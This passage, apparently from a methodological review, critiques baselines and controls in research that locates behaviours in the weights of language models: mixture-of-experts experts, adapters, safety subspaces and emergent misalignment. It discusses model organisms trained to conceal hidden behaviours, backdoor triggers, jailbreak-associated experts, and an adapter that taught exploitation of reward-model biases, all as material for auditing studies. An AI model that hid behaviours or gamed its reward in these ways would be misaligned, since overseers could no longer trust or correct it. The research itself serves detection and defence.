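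Suppose that a layer has 100 experts with 100 neurons each, and that two selections of 625 neurons both fall within the same ten experts. If each selection were random and spread evenly over those experts, the two would share 62.5% of their neurons on average, compared with 6.25% if they were drawn at random from the whole layer. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected from choosing neurons at random within each expert while keeping the actual number selected from it. For Qwen3 it was 38%. Slightly more than half of the excess over 6.25% comes from the text using the same experts, and the rest from the same neurons mattering within them.

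An expert's share of a subject's neurons correlated with the router's preference for that subject, with median correlations of 0.37–0.67. Dividing each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert had received reduced the medians to 0.16–0.38, so differences in token frequency had evidently produced part of the original relationship.

### Random experts as controls

Many studies that attribute a behaviour to particular experts compare them with an equal number of randomly chosen experts. How much this comparison shows depends on what else the random experts share with the selected ones.

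*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that blocking a single expert associated with time lowered the measured output probability by 33.7%, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. The layers in this model have many hundreds of experts, and each token uses only a few, so a random expert is unlikely to be active on the test prompts, and blocking an inactive expert has no effect. Blocking the experts identified for two other categories also had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them. A stronger control would be to block a random expert from among those active on the same prompts.

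Islam and colleagues looked for experts that encode users' preferences, such as a preferred style. For each preference feature, they ranked experts by how much more often the router chose them on tokens where the feature was active than on other tokens. Boosting the selected experts brought the original model closer to the personalized one than boosting the same number of random experts did. However, this difference in frequency fluctuates more for experts that the router uses often. Its standard deviation is four times as large for an expert that receives 20% of tokens as for one that receives 1%, so popular experts unrelated to the feature will tend to fill the top of the ranking. The comparison with random experts did not control for popularity.

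Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, selected experts that OLMoE used more often for successful jailbreaks than for refused requests, and retrained only those experts to refuse. Restoring their original weights cut the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, whereas restoring the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. The random experts are a weak comparison because retraining had left most of them unchanged. Retraining random experts instead is a better test, and it damaged the model's general abilities and made it refuse harmless requests more often.

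Liang and colleagues also report that the experts selected for different jailbreaks overlap about five times as much as random sets. They measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. If two random sets each contain a share f of all experts, the index averages about

f / (2 − f)

Two random sets of 128 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts would have an expected Jaccard index of 0.07. However, between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in the first four layers, and none were beyond the sixth. Random sets with that distribution would have an index of 0.24 to 0.30, roughly four times the baseline, so concentration in early layers could explain most of the overlap. Experts in those layers were selected more often because fluctuations between batches were larger there, while the average difference in use was similar at all depths. A separate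 comparison is more convincing, in which ranking experts by a gradient-based method gave sets with an index of 0.58 to 0.66 with the original ones.

The same formula helps interpret a result from Wang and colleagues. They ran solutions to 30 competition problems through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the sets of experts that handled most of the tokens. For solutions to the same problem written by different language models, the index was about 0.6. Random sets that each contain three quarters of the experts would have the same index, so 0.6 alone isn't evidence of shared function. Wang and colleagues base their conclusion on a better comparison, in which solutions to different problems written by the same language model overlapped about as much.

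Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used a stricter control. They asked a model the same factual question in many languages and looked for experts that received more weight when the model answered correctly. A 5% significance threshold alone would select about 200 of Qwen3's experts by chance, so they also required a minimum difference in weight and kept at most 25 experts per question. Deactivating about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made the models fail on more than 40% of questions.

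Bandarkar and colleagues used random sets of experts of the same size as one control. For another, they shuffled the questions and deactivated experts that had been selected for a different fact. These experts passed the same filters and differ mainly in the fact they supposedly encode. When the researchers excluded fewer generally active experts from the search, deactivation broke more answers, but it also broke more in the shuffled control. Some of the extra failures therefore came from experts the model needs for many questions. *What MoE Routing Controls* addresses the same problem by using random experts matched for output size or activity.

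### Four modules, four rankings

Controls of this kind compare experts with other experts. To compare an expert with a head or an adapter, we need a scale that means the same thing for all of them. Here is a constructed example in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. A behaviour's direction g has projections of length 0.05, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.62 onto the spans of four modules:

| Module | Length | Energy | Chance level | Ratio to chance | Standard score | Unrelated modules that score as high |
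|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rank-1 adapter | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.00024 | 10 | 6.5 | 1 in 700 |
| rank-32 adapter | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0078 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 1 in 13 million |
| attention head (128) | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| expert (1,536) | 0.62 | 0.384 | 0.375 | 1.02 | 0.9 | 1 in 5 |

The standard score is the distance from the chance level in standard deviations, and the last column comes from the exact Beta distribution.

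Raw energy ranks the expert first, followed by the head, the rank-32 adapter and the rank-1 adapter. This order is right if you want to know how much of g would disappear if you removed everything the module can write. Removing the expert's whole span would delete 38% of g's squared length, but it would delete about the same share of any other direction's.

Ranking the modules by their ratio to chance reverses the order. The ratio is proportional to the module's energy per dimension, so it is useful for finding a small edit with a large effect on g. It can't be used to rank modules by strength of evidence, because unrelated modules are more likely to have high ratios when their rank is low.

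Standard scores put the rank-32 adapter first and the rank-1 adapter second. They account for narrow modules fluctuating more, but they are only comparable between distributions of the same shape. The energy of a rank-1 module is the square of a quantity that follows a bell curve, so it is usually tiny and occasionally large. One in 700 unrelated rank-1 adapters scores 6.5 or more, whereas on a bell curve such a score would occur about three times in 100 billion. Using the cosine avoids the problem, since a cosine of 0.05 is only 3.2 standard deviations from zero.

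The exact probabilities keep the rank-32 adapter in first place but move the head above the rank-1 adapter, which would need a cosine of about 0.063 to equal the head's probability. These probabilities are the fairest of these measures for judging which match is hardest to explain by chance, because they have the same meaning at every rank. But a low probability doesn't imply a strong relationship. The head comes second even though it captures only 1.5 times as much of g as an unrelated head would.

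These probabilities apply to modules chosen in advance. Suppose instead that we chose each module because it scored highest of its kind in a model with as many heads and experts as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and with adapters on two matrices in each of its 48 layers. The chance that at least one module scores as high as ours is about 7% among 1,536 unrelated heads and about 12% among 96 unrelated rank-1 adapters. More than 1,000 of 6,144 unrelated experts would score at least as high as our expert. Only the rank-32 adapter's score would still be significant at the 5% level.

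The calculation also assumes that every orientation is equally likely, and scores for wide modules depend heavily on this assumption. If the expert's true chance level were 5% lower, its standard score would rise from 0.9 to 2.6, and only about one unrelated expert in 230 would score as high. The same change would barely affect the rank-1 adapter's score. Anisotropy can easily shift an expert's chance level by more than 5%, so the Beta distribution isn't a safe basis for judging experts. It is better to rank the expert among others of the same width that receive a similar number of tokens. Heads can be ranked among heads in the same way, and an adapter among adapters of the same rank trained on unrelated tasks. Researchers can then compare the percentiles across types if each reference group is large enough.

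### Singular values, update size and token frequency

The table treats all of a module's directions alike, but trained adapters rarely use theirs evenly. Suppose the rank-32 adapter has an effective rank of only 4 and its energy-weighted score is still 2.9 times chance. If it behaves like four equally strong directions, about one unrelated adapter in 47 would score as high, instead of one in 13 million. It would drop from first place to third, behind the head and the rank-1 adapter.

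None of these scores depends on how strongly a module writes overall. If a matrix M has weighted score s with g, and its inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, it typically moves the stream along g by

‖M‖ × √s

Return to equal singular values and suppose that the modules have these norms:

| Module | Norm | Typical movement along g when active | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
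| rank-1 adapter | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| rank-32 adapter | 2 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| attention head | 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| expert, before the router's weight | 40 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The expert moves the stream furthest along g because it moves the stream a long way in every direction, even though its orientation is no better than chance. The last column assumes that the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token and weights them equally. The weight of 1/8 reduces the expert's movement along g to 0.08 on the tokens it processes. The root-mean-square over all tokens is 0.02, the lowest of the four.

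The appropriate figure depends on where the behaviour occurs. If it appears in all kinds of text, the average over all tokens is relevant. If it appears only in answers about medicine, the relevant figure is how often the router chooses the expert in those answers. Norms must also be compared carefully, because an adapter's matrix is the change made by fine-tuning, while a head's or an expert's matrix includes everything it learned in pretraining.

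Even fully knowing an expert's size and how often it is used may not be enough to predict how much the model relies on it. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four common measures in three models, including how often the router chooses an expert and how large its activations are. At each of 200 tokens, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a measure, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared how much each removal damaged the model's prediction. None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and measure showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests.

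Each test used 200 tokens, so it could have missed small effects. There may also have been little to predict. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, so almost any choice of a single expert would have looked harmless.

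## Do weight differences reveal a subspace for safety or misalignment?

Researchers found most of the directions discussed so far in activations, which required examples of the behaviour. A weight difference, the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, can be computed without examples. It contains everything that training changed, so researchers have searched it for the directions that make a model safe or unsafe. If those directions formed a small, separate subspace, a developer could protect a model by keeping later training out of that subspace. According to Ponkshe and colleagues, defences such as SafeLoRA and SaLoRA depend on the assumption that such a subspace exists.

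Overlap with the weight changes from safety training suggests a safety subspace only if the changes from unrelated training overlap less. Overlap above chance isn't enough, because even adapters trained on different documents resemble each other more than random updates do.

### Keeping only the directions of alignment training

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption on five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. For each model, they calculated an alignment update by subtracting the base model's weights from those of the developer's aligned version, which follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems to get a useful update and on 4,000 harmful answers to get a harmful update.

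In each matrix they took the top k singular directions of the alignment update, projected the useful or harmful update onto their span, and added the result to the aligned model. One control, Random, used the top k directions of a random matrix. Another, Random-K, used k of the alignment update's own singular directions, chosen at random rather than by strength. All three subspaces have the same rank, so rank can't explain any difference between them.

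For all three, the share of energy that survived was at chance level, but the effect on behaviour was different. The table shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained with a quarter of the directions. Maths is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Harm is the average score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to the model's answers to dangerous requests.

| Model | Maths gain, top quarter | Maths gain, Random-K | Harm increase, top quarter | Harm increase, Random-K |
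|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The top quarter of the directions held no more of the update's energy than a random quarter, but it produced 32–46% of the increase in harm, compared with 10–24% for the random quarter. The model is evidently more sensitive to changes along the top directions, so a subspace can matter even when its projection energy is at chance level.

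Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful training alike, and so reflect general learning rather than safety. The maths results clearly support this in the two smallest models. In the other three, the top quarter and the random quarter differ by a single percentage point of accuracy, which is about the standard error for a test of 1,319 problems. The difference in harm, however, appears in all five models. With more directions, the top ones also give higher maths accuracy than random ones, by up to three points in the larger models. The conclusion may well be right, but these figures are also consistent with the top directions of alignment mattering more for harm than for maths.

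In a second experiment, more directly relevant to defences, the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay inside the alignment subspace. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if it were concentrated in that subspace. Removing the top alignment directions reduced maths ability more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

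General damage to the model doesn't explain these results. In the two Qwen models tested for it, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about one percentage point across all projections, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, didn't separate harm from usefulness either.

### Useful and harmful updates overlap most

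Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. For each update, they kept the fewest singular directions that held a chosen share η of its energy, then computed the normalized overlap between the resulting subspaces. The chance level is again max(k₁, k₂)/d.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The overlap was highest between the harmful update and the useful update, which serves as a control task. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was not the highest of the three in any layer of any of the five models. If the study had compared only those two updates, their overlap would have looked like evidence for a subspace that alignment training creates and harmful training damages.

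The researchers repeated the comparison with a safety update made by fine-tuning base models only on harmless answers. The useful update overlapped most with this safety update, far more than the harmful update did. The results also held for a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose safety training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely.

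These comparisons match the updates by energy but not by rank. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, for example, half the energy of the useful update might lie in 200 directions, half that of the harmful update in 300, and half that of the alignment update in 600. The chance level would then be 0.07 for the useful and harmful pair and 0.15 for both pairs that include the alignment update. If all three pairs scored 0.2, the first would be 2.7 times chance and the others 1.4 times. A ranking of raw scores can therefore differ from a ranking relative to chance.

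The updates also differ in their training. The useful and harmful updates both start from the aligned model and use the same settings, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from the developer's much more elaborate process. Some of the overlap between the useful and harmful updates could come from their shared starting model and settings. The safety update is a better comparison because the researchers trained it themselves, but its safety training was weak. It lowered the harm score of Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scores 1.74. Training also ran for 625 steps on the maths data and only 125 on the harmful data, so the amount of training could affect which update looks closest.

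An average over hundreds of directions also cannot rule out a small safety subspace, because one shared safety direction among 300 would add only 0.003 to the score. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can change whether a model refuses, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

They also looked for such a subspace in activations, using 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. All pairs of sets overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases the maths prompts overlapped more with a harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other. But the chance level is calculated for an isotropic space, and the procedure they describe doesn't subtract the mean activation. If a shared mean supplies 60% of the squared length, a single direction close to that mean reaches η = 50% for every prompt set,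 so any two sets have an overlap near 1. Comparing prompt sets with each other is still a fair control, but at low η a shared mean could hide real differences between them.

### What unrelated training runs have in common

A control task is most informative when everything except the data stays fixed. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, with the same optimizer settings and number of tokens. For each pair of runs he compared the top 16 output directions of every matrix, so all the subspaces had the same rank. He also computed the cosine between the two weight differences, treating each as one long list of numbers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

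| Pair of updates | Overlap of top 16 directions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.189 |
| instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 |
| instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| preferences, two seeds | 0.28 | 0.084 |
| real and half-swapped preferences | 0.27 | 0.040 |
| random subspaces | 0.04 | – |

The subspaces for instruction tuning and Python code overlap five times as much as random subspaces do. More than half of that overlap also appears between runs on unrelated data, so someone who compared an instruction-tuned model with only the random baseline could wrongly attribute the overlap to learning to follow instructions.

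The preference runs used DPO. For the control, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model trained on unswapped pairs favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, and the control did so 51% of the time. But the first model's update overlapped with the control's almost as much (0.27) as with that of a second run on unswapped pairs (0.28). Both overlaps are about seven times what would be expected by chance, and neither can be used to tell whether the model learned a preference.

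Subspace overlap misses this partly because it ignores sign. Reversing a preference reverses the push on the weights, but a matrix and its negative have the same singular directions. The cosine keeps the sign, and it was twice as high between the two real runs as between the first real run and the control. Between the second real run and the control, it was 0.001. Altaf doesn't attribute all of these differences to the preferences, because some pairs of runs share more training data than others.

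Sign matters for the safety study too. Ponkshe and colleagues used the negative of the alignment update in their comparisons, since undoing alignment should make a model more harmful. But their overlap score does not depend on the minus sign, so a harmful update that undid alignment could get the same score as one that strengthened it. Reporting the signed cosine as well would distinguish the two cases.

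Yang, Zhang and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with the safety-subspace study. They define an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of an aligned and an unaligned model, and report that changes along it mostly preserve safety, while changes orthogonal to it quickly destroy safety. But in a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every change is almost orthogonal to any one direction, including changes that break the model. When Altaf added a random update to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 64.5% to 11.9%. Showing that orthogonal changes harm safety in particular would require evidence that safety declines before maths or general knowledge does.

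The same experiment undermines another argument based on weights. A team led by Taiqiang Wu argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes an entropy-based effective rank of the weight matrices. Altaf found that a random update to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B changed this rank by only 0.5% but cut accuracy from 59.5% to about 5%. The rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether an update is useful, is superficial or ruins the model.

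### Shared directions in misaligned models

Work on emergent misalignment suggests that harmful behaviour has a common location in the weights. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) compares misaligned models trained on different narrow datasets and finds that their weight differences have high cosine similarities and share low-dimensional subspaces. Interpolating between the weights of two misaligned models also produces consistently harmful models. The paper concludes that training on the different tasks moves the parameters in the same set of directions.

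Its abstract gives no chance level, control task or matching of ranks for these similarities. The chance level matters least, since almost any visible similarity would exceed it. A comparison with harmless training matters more, because models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice share a base model, an answer format and perhaps a random seed, as well as being misaligned. Researchers could train another pair on good medical and good financial advice, with the same rank and settings, to measure how much similarity comes from the shared set-up. Misalignment could explain only the similarity in the bad pair beyond that amount.

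The interpolation result doesn't require shared directions either. If the two weight differences are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the model halfway between them is

W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

which contains both changes at half strength. Even if Δ₁ and Δ₂ were orthogonal, two half-strength changes that each promote misalignment could add up to a misaligned model. The sums of nearly orthogonal LoRA adapters described earlier worked in this way, with little interference between their tasks. Interpolation does show that the two changes don't cancel each other's effects, which overlap scores alone can't establish.

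### Does fine-tuning pull a model back towards its past?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that long early phases of training leave a strong imprint, that alignment shifts the model only shallowly away from it, and that later training tends to move the model back. The paper defines a reversion direction from the model's training history and measures how far the model's activations drift along it during new fine-tuning. This direction is in activation space, unlike the weight differences above.

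The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements, taken at several steps of several runs, exceeded the 99th percentile of an isotropic null model. Rank doesn't distort this comparison because both sides are single directions, but the null model is very easy to exceed. Its 99th percentile is only about 0.036 in 4,096 dimensions. If the drift had an effective dimension below about 30, the 99th percentile would be above 0.43. The last layer of Qwen2.5-7B has an effective dimension of 19 for ordinary activations. The drift's effective dimension could be higher or lower than that, so a suitable baseline would use drift vectors from other fine-tuning runs. Measurements from successive steps of one run are also closely related, so the 24 results shouldn't be counted as independent.

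The intervention is stronger evidence. Blocking movement along the reversion direction changed the final cosine from 0.65 to −0.21 and reduced the rate of harmful outputs from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. A random direction would be a weak control because blocking it would hardly affect the drift, whereas the reversion direction, with a cosine of 0.65, accounts for about 42% of the drift's squared length. A stronger control would block another direction that accounts for a similar share, or shrink the whole drift by an equal amount. The abstract reports neither of these controls, nor a control task. It also states that the reversion direction isn't the unique safety direction.

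*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines reversion in weight space instead, as the pretrained weights minus the aligned weights. It tests whether training examples with larger gradients also push the weights more towards the pretrained model. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this relationship appeared in every set of matrices and was strongest in the value and output matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, it came mainly from the MLP, with little or no effect in attention. The test correlates scores across examples within one set of matrices, so differences in chance level between large and small sets don't bias it. The difference between the two models suggests that reversion, if it is general, doesn't have one fixed location.

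A behaviour can also return without the weights returning to their earlier values. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edits a steering direction into a model's weights, fine-tunes the model, and finds that the behaviour recovers although training doesn't reverse the edit. Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction by 1.21% of their original size in that direction, compared with an average of 0.55% for 1,000 random directions. This measure has no sign, so it can't show whether the change reverses the edit. The paper therefore also calculates how much of the change points opposite to the edit.

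### Auditing a model from its weight difference

An auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned can look for hidden behaviours using the singular value decomposition of its weight difference. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such methods, containing 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from conversations that demonstrate it. Further training taught them not to admit to it when asked.

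*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests SVD rank truncation on these models. This method replaces each matrix of the weight difference with its strongest rank-1 piece, adds the result to the base model, and asks the new model about itself. The hope is that the strongest piece holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. The method substantially outperformed earlier ones on the models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations. In an early version of the experiment, an investigator model with ten guesses identified the behaviour in 85–98% of trials for the document-trained models and 18–38% for the conversation-trained ones.

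One explanation is that the adapters of document-trained models tend to have a lower stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction. In one of these adapters, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half the energy. But even before the models learned to hide anything, the document-trained ones confessed 59% of the time and the others 10.5%. Documents describe a behaviour in words, so a model trained on them may be better at reporting it, and truncation can't restore an ability to confess that a model never had.

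It is also unclear whether the method works by choosing the right direction or by making the update smaller. If the training against confession is fragile, shrinking the whole adapter might disable it too. Altaf tested for this with a different edit, which shrinks only the weaker directions of Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update. One version of the edit raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Shrinking every direction until the update had the same overall size as in the edited model raised accuracy by 3.4 points. For truncation, one could compare the rank-1 model with a uniformly shrunken adapter and with a model that keeps only the second-strongest direction.

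A low stable rank doesn't by itself indicate a hidden behaviour. Of the updates Altaf compared, the most concentrated came from training on Wikipedia text with the words shuffled, which leaves little to learn beyond word frequencies. The top direction of that update held 9% of the energy in one model and 21% in the other. In ordinary instruction tuning, the top direction held only 4–8%, so truncating a full fine-tuning update to rank 1 would usually discard more than 90% of its energy.

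Several behaviours may also need several directions. One adapter in the early experiments had taught a model to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. A rank-1 version revealed none of them, while rank-2 and rank-3 versions revealed three each. Investigators don't know the right rank before an audit, and trying several gives them more chances to guess correctly by luck. Scoring each model's ten guesses against the behaviours of the other models in AuditBench could provide an estimate of how often this happens.

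*Watch the Weights* (2025) keeps more directions and uses them as monitors. It takes the top output directions of the weight differences in the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices, and checks how strongly new activations align with them. In a model with a backdoor, which misbehaves when a secret trigger appears in the prompt, one direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The separation held for both harmful and harmless prompts, so the direction wasn't merely detecting harmful content. The direction was the twelfth-strongest in its matrix, so rank-1 truncation would have deleted it. But keeping a dozen or more directions per matrix gives an auditor hundreds of candidates, any of which might separate a small set of prompts by chance.

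*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) makes such candidates easier to interpret by translating them into the tokens they promote. It takes the top four directions from each of the two writing matrices in a layer and reads each direction with both signs, which gives 512 lists of tokens for a model with 32 layers. An auditor who finds a suspicious list should check how often equally suspicious lists come from a harmless fine-tune of the same model.

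Methods based on weight differences have also done poorly in outside tests. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapts the decomposition from *Watch the Weights* to detect models with backdoors. The adapted method averaged 0.456, slightly worse than guessing (0.5). But the adapters tested changed only query and value matrices, which read from the residual stream, whereas the original method examines matrices that write to it. The paper's own detector scored 0.232 at first, which means it tended to rank backdoored models as less suspicious than others. It reached 0.721 only after it received examples of backdoored training runs. A pattern that identifies one kind of bad training may therefore fail on another.

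*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by training 3–25% of a model's parameters to show it. This brings the behaviour out more readily in models that already have it. The controls include models that differ from the suspect model only in lacking the hidden behaviour, so a difference between them is much easier to attribute to that behaviour than a difference from random weights. Training too many parameters makes models with and without the behaviour respond alike.

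All methods that subtract weights need the correct starting model and accurate weights. Altaf found that the published base version of OLMo 2 1B isn't the parent of its instruction-tuned version. The cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.00, but the stable rank of their difference is 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real update, so an auditor who looked only at the spectrum wouldn't notice the mistake. Rounding in the published files also erased 39% of the changes to individual weights from the same model's later preference stage and 52% of those from its reinforcement-learning stage. Only 13% and 3% of the singular directions, respectively, were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

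## Does overlap with a direction show which module causes a behaviour?

An overlap score measures how closely a module's output aligns with a direction. Whether that output changes the model's behaviour also depends on its size and on what later layers do with it, so even a well-calibrated score can point to the wrong module. Researchers can test this using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model broadly misaligned. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause it. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, that adapter must be responsible, and researchers can check whether they would have found it using overlap.

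### A responsible adapter with a cosine of 0.04

In 2025, a team led by Anna Soligo and Edward Turner trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, using rank-32 adapters on every matrix. The model has 48 layers and a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. After training, 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. To get a misalignment direction at each layer, the team subtracted the mean activation for aligned answers from the mean for misaligned ones. When they added one of these directions to the original model's residual stream, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned.

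Removing a direction taken from one fine-tune also reduced misalignment in others. The team took the direction from a fine-tune with only nine rank-1 adapters, each on the down-projection of a different layer. Projecting it out of the residual stream cut that model's misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Doing the same in a model with 336 adapters, trained on extreme-sports advice, cut its misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

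They then trained a single rank-1 adapter on one down-projection. The adapter caused emergent misalignment by itself, yet the cosine between its output vector, B, and the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

If every orientation is equally likely, 0.04 is about 2.9 standard deviations from zero, and one unrelated adapter in 240 would score at least that high in absolute value, which is the relevant measure because the sign of B is arbitrary. The score could be unremarkable if the directions are anisotropic. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared directions from independently trained misaligned versions of the same model and found a cosine of 0.90, against an empirical null of 0.11. If unrelated directions typically reach 0.11, the effective dimension is only about 80, and 0.04 is lower than most chance scores.

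That null applies to directions taken from activations, however, and B comes from weights. If B's orientation is unrelated to the dominant axes of the stream, the uniform null model still holds. Training rank-1 adapters on good medical advice at the same layer would show how often their B vectors reach a cosine of 0.04. A search by overlap couldn't have identified the adapter with any confidence, because even under the uniform null model, the highest cosine among 96 unrelated rank-1 adapters would be at least 0.04 about a third of the time.

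The team still had some evidence that B and the misalignment direction are related. When they removed the direction from B at layer 24, misalignment fell by 30%. That is a large effect for an edit that changes B by 4% of its length. A useful control would remove an unrelated direction that also has a cosine of 0.04 with B. Projecting the misalignment direction out of the whole stream reduced misalignment by 76% when done at layer 24 and by 98% when done at every layer. These two results are weaker evidence about the adapter, because the projection also removes whatever the frozen layers wrote along that direction.

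They also steered the model with B and with the misalignment direction separately and compared the changes in later activations. The cosine between those changes was 0.42, significantly higher than for random vectors. Random vectors are a lenient baseline because they may not change the model's answers at all. Two vectors that each cause some other strong change in behaviour would be a stricter baseline.

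The same team's follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026), found that different fine-tunes again converged on one linear representation of general misalignment, but that a narrow solution also exists. A model can learn to give bad advice in the trained area alone if training includes a KL-divergence penalty, which discourages changes to the model's output probabilities. The general solution had a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The narrow direction would make a better control than a random one, because a module that overlaps equally with the general and narrow directions may only be adding information about medicine.

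### How can a nearly orthogonal vector have the same effect?

Let q be the unit direction in which a small change to the stream raises the behaviour fastest. A small push along a unit vector b then has an effect proportional to b·q. Researchers usually don't know q, so they measure b·g, where g is a difference of means. The two are related by

b·q = (b·g)(g·q) + remainder

and the remainder can have any size up to √(1 − (b·g)²) × √(1 − (g·q)²).

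Suppose g has a cosine of 0.3 with q, and b has a cosine of 0.04 with g. The first term is 0.012, while the remainder can be anything from −0.95 to 0.95. The measured overlap is therefore almost no evidence about b's effect. It would be much stronger evidence if g were close to q, but a difference of means also contains everything else that distinguishes misaligned text, such as its subject and tone.

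A constructed example shows how later layers can make two such vectors more similar. Let b = (1, 0, 0) and g = (0, 1, 0), and suppose a later layer adds the first two coordinates, multiplies the sum by c, and writes the result to the third. The vectors become (1, 0, c) and (0, 1, c), and their cosine rises from 0 to c²/(1 + c²). With c = 0.85 this is 0.42, the value the team measured. The layer in this example is linear, so the convergence doesn't require the nonlinearities that the team suggested as the reason for it.

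Other behaviours also have several effective directions. *Interim Research Report* describes a version of Gemma 3 12B trained, using a rank-4 adapter on one MLP, to choose safe options over risky ones. The adapter learned to add almost the same vector at every token. The researchers then trained a steering vector directly, and it worked slightly better. The steering vector's cosine with the adapter's vector was about 0.5, which is far above chance but leaves three quarters of the steering vector's squared length orthogonal to the adapter's vector. They cite earlier work that found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that all make a model write code.

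Two directions can also overlap heavily and have different effects. Soligo and Turner's team made separate directions for sexist, medical and financial misalignment. Their cosine similarities with the general misalignment direction ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. Steering with the sexism direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist, but steering with the general direction did not.

Even knowing q isn't enough for large changes, because q shifts as the model changes. Nadaf computed the gradient, with respect to the weights, of a misalignment margin, which measures how much more probability the model assigns to misaligned answers than to aligned ones. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0192 with this gradient, compared with 0.0000029 for a random step. But a first step on harmless chat had a cosine of 0.0233, and one on insecure code with mismatched prompts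 had 0.0316. The complete weight changes of three misaligned models had cosines five to seven times smaller than that of the first step on insecure code. Ranking these changes by cosine would therefore put the harmless chat step above the complete changes of the misaligned models.

### Do higher-rank adapters shift activations more consistently?

Other researchers reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct by training a rank-4 or rank-32 adapter on one layer at a time. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task, subtracted one model's activations from the other's at the trained layer, and computed the cosines between the resulting shifts at different tokens. The shifts were much more similar to each other with the rank-32 adapters than with the rank-4 adapters.

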